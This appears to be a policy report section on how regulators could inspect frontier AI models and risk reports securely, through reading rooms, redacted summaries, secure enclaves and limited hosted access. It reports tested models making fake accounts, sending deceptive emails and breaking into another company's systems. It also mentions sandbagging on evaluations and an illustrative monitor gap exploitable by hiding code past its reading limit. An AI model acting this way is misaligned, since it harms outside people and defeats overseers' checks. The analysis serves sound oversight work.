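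The institute's July tests show what a second tester can add. The institute reported 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including fake accounts and deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Because the institute published these findings, other testers could learn from them.

The same tests also support isolation. The models could reach real people because the institute had given them internet access. In a separate case, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems after a testing contractor's mistake left it connected to the internet. Properly separating a network to protect it from spies also stops a model inside from reaching outside people or systems. The agency would still have to stop the model from attacking the classified network itself, which is a serious worry after the Mythos exercise. Some risks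 also appear only when a model has internet access, so isolated tests can't replace all tests on connected systems.

### Should a civilian agency be in charge?

The administration defends its scheme on grounds of security and avoiding regulation. In the order, it promises to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries and states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models. There are good reasons to put the NSA at the centre of the scheme. The agency already has cleared staff and separate networks, and it knows more than a civilian office about how foreign states attack. An adversary could also learn from a published threshold which abilities the US government considers most dangerous.

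That argument supports keeping the test questions secret more than it supports hiding the rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants stronger federal rules on AI, objected to the unpublished framework in a post quoted by Nolan: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Smaller developers and those with open models told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval.

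Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, dislikes the framework for nearly the opposite reason. He called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's policy. He has a point about how the framework works in practice, whatever the order's text promises. VandeHei reported that the administration rejected or pulled back several models, which suggests that a developer can't always ignore a voluntary review. Secrecy makes this worse, because a company that is refused can't compare its treatment with a competitor's.

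Representative Lori Trahan argues that oversight of frontier AI should move from the national security apparatus to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put this oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Congress could call a civilian agency's director to a public hearing and get fuller answers than an NSA director could give.

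The objection to her plan is that civilian agencies have a poor record of protecting sensitive information. OPM lost millions of background checks, and an intruder read the OCC's email for about 21 months. CAISI would be a weak choice now because, according to ABC News, it has no permanent leader. A new law could give it a director and a budget, but building secure rooms and hiring cleared staff would take time.

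A civilian agency can keep its secrets on classified networks. The Energy Department is a civilian agency, and it safeguards the designs of American nuclear weapons. CAISI's agreements with developers already allow tests in classified environments. Congress could put a civilian agency in charge, have it store model weights and details of unpatched flaws on classified networks, and require it to publish its procedures and the number of models it turns down each year. A developer could learn from those publications whether it was the only one refused, and a spy would gain very little from them.

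## Can officials read sensitive documents without keeping a copy?

Officials could read a developer's risk report in a secure reading room, a guarded room where approved people may read material but not take copies away. A spy who later broke into their agency would find their notes but not the report. Patent lawyers, members of parliament and British security engineers have all used such rooms. Their experience suggests that a reading room protects long documents well but short ideas poorly, because a reader can remember a short idea. A developer can also put less detail in the government's copy.

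### What a visit would involve

No government seems to run a reading room for AI companies' risk reports. The steps below are therefore based mostly on a US court's rules for inspecting source code and the European Parliament's rules for reading trade documents. Suppose three CAISI officials want to read a 300-page report on a model that its developer uses only internally.

1. The agency sends the developer the readers' names and past employers. The developer can object to someone who is about to join a rival. If the two sides can't agree, a judge or another outsider decides.
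2. Each reader gets a security briefing and signs a promise not to copy or disclose the report.
3. On arrival, the readers lock away their phones and laptops, and an attendant writes down the time.
4. They read on a computer that has no connection to the internet or to other machines. They can search the report but can't copy it to a drive, and the computer logs which pages each person opens.
5. They take notes by hand on numbered, watermarked paper, and can ask for printouts of the few pages they need to support a decision.
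6. When they leave, the attendant checks that nothing is missing. The notes go into a safe at the agency.

The agency also needs a record it can use months later. It should keep the readers' conclusions, the developer's answers to their questions, and a cryptographic hash of each file they read. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a different hash, and a thief can't reconstruct the file from the hash. If the developer later produces the file in a dispute, the agency can recalculate the hash to see whether anyone has altered it. This works only if the developer still has the original, so the agreement should require the developer to keep each file for several years and set a penalty for losing one.

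Notes taken in a reading room need strong protection even when they are short. An official who reads 300 pages will write down the most worrying parts, so a spy might prefer ten pages of notes to the whole report. An agency that types up the notes and emails them around the office loses much of the security that the reading room provides.

### Where to put the room

| Location | Where a spy could steal the report | Who could interfere with the review | Main practical problem |
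|---|---|---|---|
| The company | The company's own systems, as before | The developer, which runs the computer and may see what officials look up | Officials have to visit each developer |
| The agency | The company, or the agency's offline copy | Officials, who could keep the report longer than agreed | The agency has to build and guard the room |
| A neutral site, such as a law firm | The company or the host | The host, especially if one side pays it | Both sides have to trust the host's staff and security |

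A reading room at the company adds the least to the risk of theft, because it creates no new copy of the report. The remaining risk at the agency (g in the earlier formula) is the chance that a reader talks or that someone steals the notes. A reading room at the agency still contains a government copy, although a hacker in another country would struggle to reach a computer that isn't connected to any network.

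The company's office is probably the best place for officials to read about training methods or the protection of model weights, since this information is worth the most to a thief. But it is a bad place to investigate a developer suspected of lying, because the developer could alter or delete files before the officials arrive.

### Proposals for AI

Few proposals apply the idea to AI, and the closest ones are about auditors rather than government officials. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) contains the most detailed one, for auditors who work for the company or alongside its staff. Generalist auditors would read policies and governance documents on ordinary company systems. Technical evaluators would examine weights, records of dangerous-capability tests and security incidents in a "clean room", a computing environment with no outside network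 and no way to export data. The software would disable the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and log everything the evaluators did.

For the most sensitive material, such as details of a new vulnerability, auditors would have to go in person to a room at the developer's headquarters built to the standard for classified information. If the company still withheld technical evidence, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't check. Officials who use a reading room could do the same, so that nobody takes a partial review to mean there are no problems.

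Two papers propose similar access for outsiders. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) suggests hosting auditors in a secure research environment at the developer's offices, a practice common in other industries despite the cost of travel. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting auditors work either on the company's premises or on a laptop that the company supplies and monitors. The laptop is more convenient, but someone could photograph its screen at home.

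Companies already let some outsiders read internal documents. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic showed existing internal material to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. This is evidence that document review can work without a regulator holding the files, although METR, unlike a regulator with legal powers, depends on the company's cooperation.

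### Source code in patent lawsuits

In a patent lawsuit, a company often has to show its source code, the human-readable instructions for its software, to experts working for the other side. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a template for this, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. Under its optional section on source code, the owner provides the code on a secured computer in a secured room, normally at the office of the owner's lawyers. The owner's staff may watch the experts, but only to make sure they don't record or copy anything.

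The visitors can search all the code the owner produces. They can also request numbered paper copies of limited portions for court filings, expert reports or trial. They must lock these pages away, must not scan them, and must keep a list of everyone who has inspected the code.

The two sides sometimes disagree over how many pages are reasonable. In one case, Apple wanted any request for more than 30 pages to be presumed excessive, and the total capped at 250 pages or 10% of the code, whichever was greater. A different California court rejected both limits as arbitrary, according to eDiscovery Law's *Farstone Tech., Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2014). An AI agency would do well to reject such limits too. Three pages may be enough to prove that a safeguard failed, but nobody can know how many will be needed before reading the report.

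The template also limits how people can use what they remember. Anyone who sees the most sensitive material may not help write patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends. The experts can't be past or current employees of either side or of a competitor, and the material's owner has 14 days to object to each expert. An agency could similarly bar an official who had read about a training method from working on that subject at a rival lab for two years. But a ban on anyone who had ever worked for an AI company would exclude many of the people best able to understand the report.

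In one lawsuit, a judge let Apple ban phones from the review room and require the other side's reviewers to use an encrypted Apple computer even for their notes, according to eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. The rule about notes suits a regulator less well. Officials should bring their own paper, because a developer that could read their notes would learn what they suspected.

It is hard to know how often secrets leak from these reviews, because someone who discloses code to the wrong person must tell the code's owner immediately but doesn't have to tell the public. The system also relies on a judge who can order a company to produce more code and punish anyone who breaks the rules. CAISI has no comparable power over a developer that volunteers its files.

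### Huawei's code in Banbury

British telephone companies used a lot of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company that the government did not fully trust. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, and the staff examined the company's products and source code for weaknesses. They needed the same level of clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. From 2014 the work was overseen by a board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair.

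The centre was good at finding faults. In 2018, with 38 staff, it completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to telephone companies, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. The board blamed poor engineering, and the National Cyber Security Centre did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects. The board published its full analysis without a confidential annex. Officials can therefore keep a company's code secret and still tell the public a lot about its quality.

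But the staff couldn't be sure that the code they read was the code running in British networks. To check, they needed to build the software themselves and compare it with what Huawei had shipped, and Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this to work at scale. Partly for that reason, the board could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. By the end of 2020, Huawei had supplied eight product builds that the centre could match to the source code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*.

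An official reading an AI developer's report would have the same problem. The report might accurately describe a monitoring system that the company switched off last week. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that reports are hard to verify without access to the models and the systems around them, though they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That seems optimistic, since an unfavorable report could delay a valuable product.

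The centre also depended on Huawei. Its managing director needed a letter from Huawei delegating authority over money and hiring, and the letter lapsed for a time in December 2020. Huawei was late in meeting six of the centre's nine hardware requests that year, although the board found that this hadn't harmed the centre's work. More seriously, a contractual matter limited the National Cyber Security Centre's freedom to choose which products to examine. The board objected that the government alone should make that choice.

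There is no public report of anyone stealing Huawei's code from Banbury. British security teams and Huawei's headquarters had both approved the building. But the annual audit by the accountants Ernst & Young did not examine who could enter the building or log in to its computers, so its good results are weak evidence that the code was safe.

### The trade texts that got out

The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) was a proposed trade deal between the European Union and the United States. Its negotiating texts were confidential, which annoyed members of parliament who might have to vote on the result. In December 2015 the two sides agreed to let members of national parliaments read the texts in secure rooms at ministries in their own countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing *TTIP reading rooms in EU Member States* (2016).

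The European Parliament already had its own reading room. Under its *Specific modalities for the consultation of TTIP non-consolidated and consolidated documents* (2015), a member could book up to two hours, normally alone, with a staff member present throughout. Readers could take handwritten notes on watermarked paper and carry them home. The German room opened twice a day for two hours and let members take notes but not copy quotations, according to Correctiv's *35 square meters of transparency* (2016). The US Senate had stricter rules for the texts of a separate Pacific trade deal. Senators could not bring assistants or take any notes, according to a radio host quoted in The Independent's *TTIP controversy*.

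Some of the documents combined the European and American positions in one text, so readers could see what each side was proposing. But they could not easily get help understanding it. A German member who had to paraphrase a clause from memory couldn't ask a trade lawyer what its exact words meant. An AI official who isn't a biologist would have the same problem with a report on a model's ability to design viruses, so the agency should put a biologist on the list of readers from the start.

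In May 2016 Greenpeace published 248 pages of the confidential documents. It also put copies in its own glass reading room outside the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin, but police shut the room two days later, according to Gulf Times' *Authorities shut Greenpeace TTIP reading room* (2016). Greenpeace suspected that someone had altered its copy to help investigators trace a leaker, so it retyped the text without those alterations, according to its *Leaked text shows attempts to undermine EU environment and health protection laws*. Hidden marks may deter a careless leaker, but they are less useful against a recipient who knows to look for them.

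Greenpeace did not reveal its source, but the documents probably didn't come from a reading room. Copying 248 pages by hand at 15 minutes a page would take 62 hours, or 31 two-hour visits, with an attendant in the room. Negotiators and officials on both sides had easier access to the texts. If one of them was the source, the reading rooms worked and the leak happened elsewhere. Similarly, showing a report to CAISI in a guarded room does little to protect it if the developer also emails the file to four other agencies.

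The harm from the leak is also disputed. Greenpeace thought the texts showed a threat to European environmental and health rules, while an EU official called the affair "a storm in a teacup", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will TTIP negotiations survive Greenpeace document dump?* (2016).

### Disclosing less

Charnock and colleagues sort what a developer could disclose about its internal models into four categories. They count a model as internal if it does important work inside the company, such as AI research or writing training code, even if the public can use it too. The table gives examples from each category.

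| Category | Example of a question to answer | What the answer could give away | A way to limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones in areas such as hacking? | Research strategy, or a new training run | Tell regulators first and the public later; give relative figures for computing power |
| Usage | How long do the models work without human direction? | How the company organises its research | Describe tasks broadly, for example as "coding" |
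| Safety mitigations | What safeguards does the company use, and how has it tested them? | Ways to evade the monitoring | Redact the details; send documents through encrypted channels |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid, and who has access? | Weak internal rules, which would embarrass the company | Publish a summary and agree to keep the full review confidential |

They recommend reporting every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. If a company can't answer everything, they would start with four topics: the worrying behaviour it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from public ones, its safeguards, and how much of the work on its training systems is reviewed by human experts.

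Most of these methods hide details from the public rather than from regulators. A draft AI bill summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan would also do this, by letting developers redact their published reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But a developer that fears its information will be stolen from the regulator can use the same methods on the regulator's copy and let officials see the hidden details in a reading room.

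Here is a made-up entry on human review, as a company might write it for its own staff:

> In October, our internal model wrote 12,400 of the 15,500 changes to the code that trains its successor. Engineers read 3,100 of the model's changes before using them, or a quarter, down from half in July. An AI monitor checked the other 9,300, but it reads only the first 2,000 words of each change. Forty of those 9,300 affected how we train the new model to refuse dangerous requests.

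The company could send the regulator this instead:

> In October, an internal model wrote about 80% of the changes to our training code. Engineers reviewed a quarter of those, down from half in July. An AI monitor checked the rest, but it has a known gap that we will close by December 15. Forty of the changes that engineers didn't review affected safety training.

The regulator can still see that people are checking less of the model's work and that the monitor has a fault. It could ask engineers to review the 40 changes immediately and send someone to read the full entry. A thief would learn that the monitor has a fault, but not that they could exploit it by hiding harmful code after the first 2,000 words.

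The summary keeps the number 40 because "some changes" could mean two or two thousand, and the exact number would hardly help a thief. A developer can likewise ask of each detail in a report whether an official might decide differently without it and whether an attacker could use it.

A summary can also mislead, deliberately or not. The regulator can discourage this by checking a random sample of the summary's claims against the originals in the reading room. Suppose a summary contains 20 claims, two of them misleading. Checking five gives a 45% chance of finding at least one misleading claim, and checking ten gives a 76% chance. The regulator should choose the sample after it receives the summary, so that the developer can't prepare only the claims it expects to be checked.

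### Speed, control and evidence

Reading rooms are slow. Suppose each of the three CAISI officials needs ten hours with the 300-page report. If the room admits one person at a time and opens for two hours twice a day, as in Germany, they'll need 15 sessions, or seven and a half working days, which is a large part of a 30-day review. Longer opening hours and a few more desks would remove most of that delay, but other delays are harder to avoid. New staff at the Huawei centre typically waited six months for a clearance, and they could do their main work only on site. During the pandemic, the centre's product evaluations fell to 24 a year, partly because fewer people could be in the building.

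A locked room and watermarked paper do little to protect a report whose valuable part is one sentence about a training method, because readers will remember that sentence. The developer should leave it out unless officials need it to judge the risk.

A developer that hosts the room may also try to control what officials publish, as the labs in the Reuters story tried to do with the outside evaluators. A company can fairly check a public report for trade secrets, but it shouldn't be able to remove a conclusion it dislikes. The agency could show the company a draft and consider its objections, then make the final decision on what to publish.

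The most serious problem with not keeping a copy is the loss of evidence. An official might read a document in March that describes a gap in a monitor and contains the developer's promise to fix it in April. If the model exploited the gap in September, the developer could deny ever having made the promise. An agency with only handwritten notes would have weak evidence, particularly if the official who wrote them had since left. Its evidence would be much stronger if it had the file's fingerprint, a printout of the page containing the promise, and a rule requiring the developer to keep the original.

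Once an agency suspects that a developer has broken the law, it should take a full copy of the relevant files. The developer then has a reason to destroy the originals, which makes the risk of someone stealing the copy worth accepting. The agency can keep the copy on a classified network and delete it when the case ends.

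## Can officials test a model without holding it?

Officials who want to know whether a model can break into a company's network have to test it, because the developer's report covers only what the developer tried. They can do most of this testing through limited access, in which the developer or a neutral host keeps the weights. A thief who breaches the agency then can't copy the model, but may still be able to use it with a stolen login.

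The table lists five ways to let officials test a model, starting with the one where the least information leaves the company. A secure enclave is protected hardware that hides the model from the tester and the test from the developer.

| Form of access | What a thief could take by breaching the tester | What the tester can learn | What the developer sees of the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing on the developer's premises | Notes and findings | Potentially everything, including how the model works inside | Potentially everything, since the tests run on its computers |
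| Queries to a model that the developer hosts | A login, the test questions and the model's answers | What the model does, but often not why | Every question and answer, unless it agrees not to record them |
| Queries with safeguards reduced | The same, but the login opens a more dangerous model and the answers may be dangerous too | What the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards | The same |
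| Secure enclave | The test questions and any answers sent to the tester | The results of tests that both sides have approved | The test code it approves, but not the questions |
| Copy of the weights on government machines | The model itself | Nearly everything, including how the model behaves after someone alters it | Only what the agency chooses to share |

The risk of theft doesn't always increase from one row of the table to the next. Unlike a hosted model, an enclave requires an encrypted copy of the weights. But a thief who breaks into the tester's office gains less from an enclave than from a login to a model with few safeguards.

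### Testing a model that the developer runs

Officials can visit the developer to use methods that need access to the weights, such as reading the signals inside a model while it answers, and leave with only their notes. But visits suit a few planned tests better than a month of trial and error.

Officials can run most tests by sending queries to the model, but the answers can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 requests for help with making a virus. It may lack the ability to help, or its safeguards may be working. Officials can find out by sending the same requests to a version with reduced safeguards. However, that version is also the most useful one for a thief to access, and an agency that asks it for dangerous instructions may end up storing them.

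Officials also have to trust that the developer has connected them to the right model. A dishonest developer could give them a safer version to test and then release a different one. Testing the public version on launch day would help expose this, but by then the review would be over.

A developer that can read the test questions might train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. A leak usually makes a model look more capable than it is, but in a safety test the developer may want it to look less capable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could train a model to underperform on particular tests, or to behave safely only on them. Government questions may also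 be sensitive in themselves, for example if they describe an unpatched flaw in military equipment.

Contracts can forbid the developer from recording testers' questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, a Google DeepMind statement, that such agreements have long kept outside testers' questions confidential. The testers still have to trust the developer to comply.

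It is unclear which form of access CAISI normally uses. Experts from other agencies can join its tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to ExecutiveGov, so a single review could involve logins at several agencies. The unpublished US framework reportedly calls for high-security storage and detailed logs, which would fit either a hosted model or a government copy.

In Britain, the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes a team that works closely with Anthropic and OpenAI to find weaknesses in their safeguards. The team would need to test each new version of the safeguards, but it could do so by querying models that the companies host.

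### How a secure enclave works

An enclave is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company that owns the computer can't read it. With the right software, two organisations that don't trust each other can use one to run a test together:

1. Either side rents the enclave from a cloud provider. It can switch the enclave off but gets no other special powers.
2. The chip creates a new encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops.
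3. As each layer of software loads, the enclave records its hash. The chip signs the list of hashes with a key derived from a secret number that the manufacturer built into it.
4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it agreed to.
5. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both through encrypted connections. Each side also submits its code, which runs only after both have approved it.
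6. The enclave sends the results to whichever side the two agreed on, then shuts down.

The signed hashes also make it harder for a developer to swap in different software. But officials would still need to confirm that the weights the developer submitted are the ones it plans to release.

The fifth step is difficult because the code that runs a model can be a trade secret, and a tester who can't read the code can't rule out that it copies the questions to the developer. Trask and colleagues suggest hiding the secret parts of the code while software checks that they use only operations on an approved list. The list would include simple operations, such as adding two sets of numbers, but none that can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code couldn't send the questions out.

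OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for this kind of testing, ran a trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on a test and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, instead of Anthropic's own, and five rows of a public biology dataset instead of the institute's secret questions. It showed that the two organisations could follow the procedure, but neither put a real secret at risk.

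Singapore's AI safety institute, a government body, has already tested a company's proprietary model without holding it. In 2026 Google let the institute and a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. The Singapore institute used private questions about harmful content in Singapore. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see their questions or the model's responses, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

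The pilot protected Google's secrets better than it protected the testers' secrets. Some of Gemini's code used Google's own operations, which were too hard to replace for the project, so the testers could not inspect everything or check it against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The enclave also ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer conspire against the user. That is less reassuring when the cloud provider also owns the model, so a government with very sensitive questions should insist on a different host.

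Flash Lite also fitted on a single graphics chip. The largest models need many chips, and someone who watched the timing of messages between those chips might learn something about the model. Trask and colleagues plan to try larger clusters next. They put the loss of computing speed from encryption at under 5%, but lawyers and engineers still have to agree on every test.

That need for agreement makes enclaves better for a fixed list of questions than for exploration. An official who notices something odd in an answer can't ask a follow-up unless the approved code allows it. The same limit would keep a thief who stole the official's login from chatting with the model. The thief could try to slip in new questions, which the developer couldn't read, but the developer would still have to approve the run.

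NIST is also working with OpenMined on tests that protect sensitive test data as well as developers' secrets. If that work succeeds, CAISI could run its secret benchmarks in an enclave and use ordinary queries for its other tests.

### When a tester needs the weights

Some tests require direct access to the weights. For example, researchers might change the signals inside a model to see whether it is hiding an ability, or retrain it to see how easily a thief could remove its safeguards. They can do some of this on the developer's premises. An agency has a stronger case for having its own copy if it suspects the developer of cheating, or if the test would reveal classified information to the developer's staff.

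The risk is much greater when an agency holds its own copy of a model, because it can't take back a copy that gets out. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An agency would presumably guard its copy better than a loose group of researchers did, but it would also attract more capable thieves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers may need to keep weights even from some of their own staff.

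### What RUSI's paper recommends

Hurel and colleagues wrote their paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies, testing organisations and government. The paper covers only independent evaluators' access to closed models and explicitly excludes access by government regulators and law enforcement.

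Its main product is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access would help with each kind of attack or mistake. "High" means that the attack would be much harder without that access. "Medium" means that the access helps significantly but isn't the main route, and "low" that it helps only a little. These are some of the ratings:

| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen logins | Access that outlasts permission |
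|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals, including weights | High | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | High | Medium | Not rated |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

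Queries get a medium rating for theft because a thief can use them for distillation. Researchers have also recovered part of a commercial model by querying it. The high rating for accidental exposure of test results matters most to an agency because every form of access produces results, so even an agency that never holds the weights can expose a list of the model's weaknesses.

The ratings are less useful for comparing damage. The matrix rates stolen logins "medium" for both query access and read access to the weights, although losing the weights would usually be far worse. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some threats as hypothetical, so a developer should use the matrix as a checklist and make its own estimate of the harm.

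They also list controls for each risk. The most useful ones for an agency's logins are:

- physical security keys, and no more access for each person than the test requires
- logs of each session, and reviews that look for unusual patterns of queries
- logins that expire automatically, and a search for forgotten accounts
- contracts that require notice of a breach and the destruction of data
- a check of the tester's own security before access begins

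The paper makes developers responsible for all the technical controls and both sides responsible for most of the others. That would leave a gap at an agency, because the developer can require a security key but can't patch an official's laptop or protect the transcripts stored on it.

The technical advice for independent evaluators also applies well to government agencies, because a stolen password works the same way in both settings. The contractual advice is less applicable, since a developer can drop an independent evaluator that fails a security check but may not be able to refuse a regulator with legal powers. Agencies also have to answer to Congress, handle public-records requests and work with other agencies. Their advantages include classified networks and staff with security clearances.

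### What someone can do with a stolen login

On April 21, 2026, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online forum were using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected companies. They gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, through a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Fortune (2026) describes the forum as a private Discord chat.

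Anthropic at first told CBS News only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had found no breach of its own systems. According to VKTR, it had not yet confirmed how the group got in or whether it had cut off their access.

This is probably the April incident in Anthropic's August risk report, which attributes it to contractors who labelled data rather than contractors who evaluated models. Anthropic could check its own records, so its explanation is probably more reliable than the early press reports. In both accounts, the cause was access that came through a contractor, and an agency's access might also come through one.

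Limited access prevented the worst outcome, theft of the model's weights, so Anthropic could cut the contractors off once it learned of the intrusion. But the group could use the model for about two weeks before that. Bloomberg's source said the group had not used it for cybersecurity, but a criminal gang with the same access would have had good reason to use it for hacking.

The xAI key that a government employee posted online shows that officials can leak access to a model in much the same way. The damage from a stolen key depends on what the model can do, how many questions the thief can ask and how long the key works. An agency and a developer can limit all three.

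### A 30-day review

Suppose eight CAISI officials have 30 days to test an unreleased model that its developer hosts. They plan to give the model 300 secret tasks, with ten attempts at each, which makes 3,000 conversations, and they want 1,500 more for follow-up questions. These numbers are invented, since Hurel and colleagues recommend limits on access but don't suggest figures.

**Accounts.** Each official gets a personal account and a physical security key, so nobody has to share a password. Only three of the eight can use the version with reduced safeguards, and only from test computers in a locked room. The developer blocks logins from any other machine. The officials set all this up before the 30 days begin, because paperwork could otherwise take up the first week.

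**Query limits.** The developer caps the whole team at 4,500 conversations and each account at 300 a day. A thief who used one account for two weeks, as in the Mythos case, could have at most 4,200 conversations, less than half of the roughly 10,000 that Anthropic considers enough for a successful distillation attack. Without a cap, a thief running 5,000 a day would reach 10,000 in two days.

The total can also reveal unauthorized use. If the officials have had 1,000 conversations by day ten and the counter is at 3,000, somebody else is using the model. But a cap does little against a hacker who needs only one good answer, so the accounts with reduced safeguards need the locked room as well. Officials who need more conversations should be able to get them within a day by explaining why. Otherwise a developer could use the cap to end an awkward line of questioning.

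The developer logs which account connected, from which machine, when, and how much text it sent, but agrees not to keep the questions or answers, which the agency stores itself. The developer can then notice a login at 3 a.m. without reading the government's tests. It would not notice an official misusing the model during working hours, so a second official should read a random sample of the transcripts each week. If the model fits in an enclave, the agency could also run its 300 secret tasks there and use the hosted model only for follow-up questions.

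*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a UK government test in July 2026 affected outside parties. This shows that testers need to secure their own systems too. The lessons drawn by the institute that ran the test included monitoring tests live and allowing internet access only where a test needs it.

Every login session ends after 12 hours, and all the accounts close automatically on day 30. On day 31 both sides try the old accounts to confirm they no longer work. If the developer later fixes a fault and wants a retest, the officials get new accounts with a new end date. The agency deletes the transcripts within another 30 days, except those that support its findings.

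**Notice of breaches.** Each side tells the other within 24 hours of suspecting an intruder in any system involved in the test, even if it doesn't know whether the intruder took anything. The duty covers contractors and other agencies with accounts. The developer suspends the affected accounts immediately and investigates afterwards. Officials might lose a day of testing to a false alarm, so the agreement should add any lost days to the end of the review.

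These terms would not stop a foreign state that had taken control of an official's computer. It could wait for the official to log in with the security key, then read the answers on the screen or send its own questions. The developer would see nothing unusual in requests that came from the right machine, at the right time of day and within the limit. The agency would have to catch the intruder itself, for example by asking officials to check at the end of each day that the log shows only as many conversations as they had.
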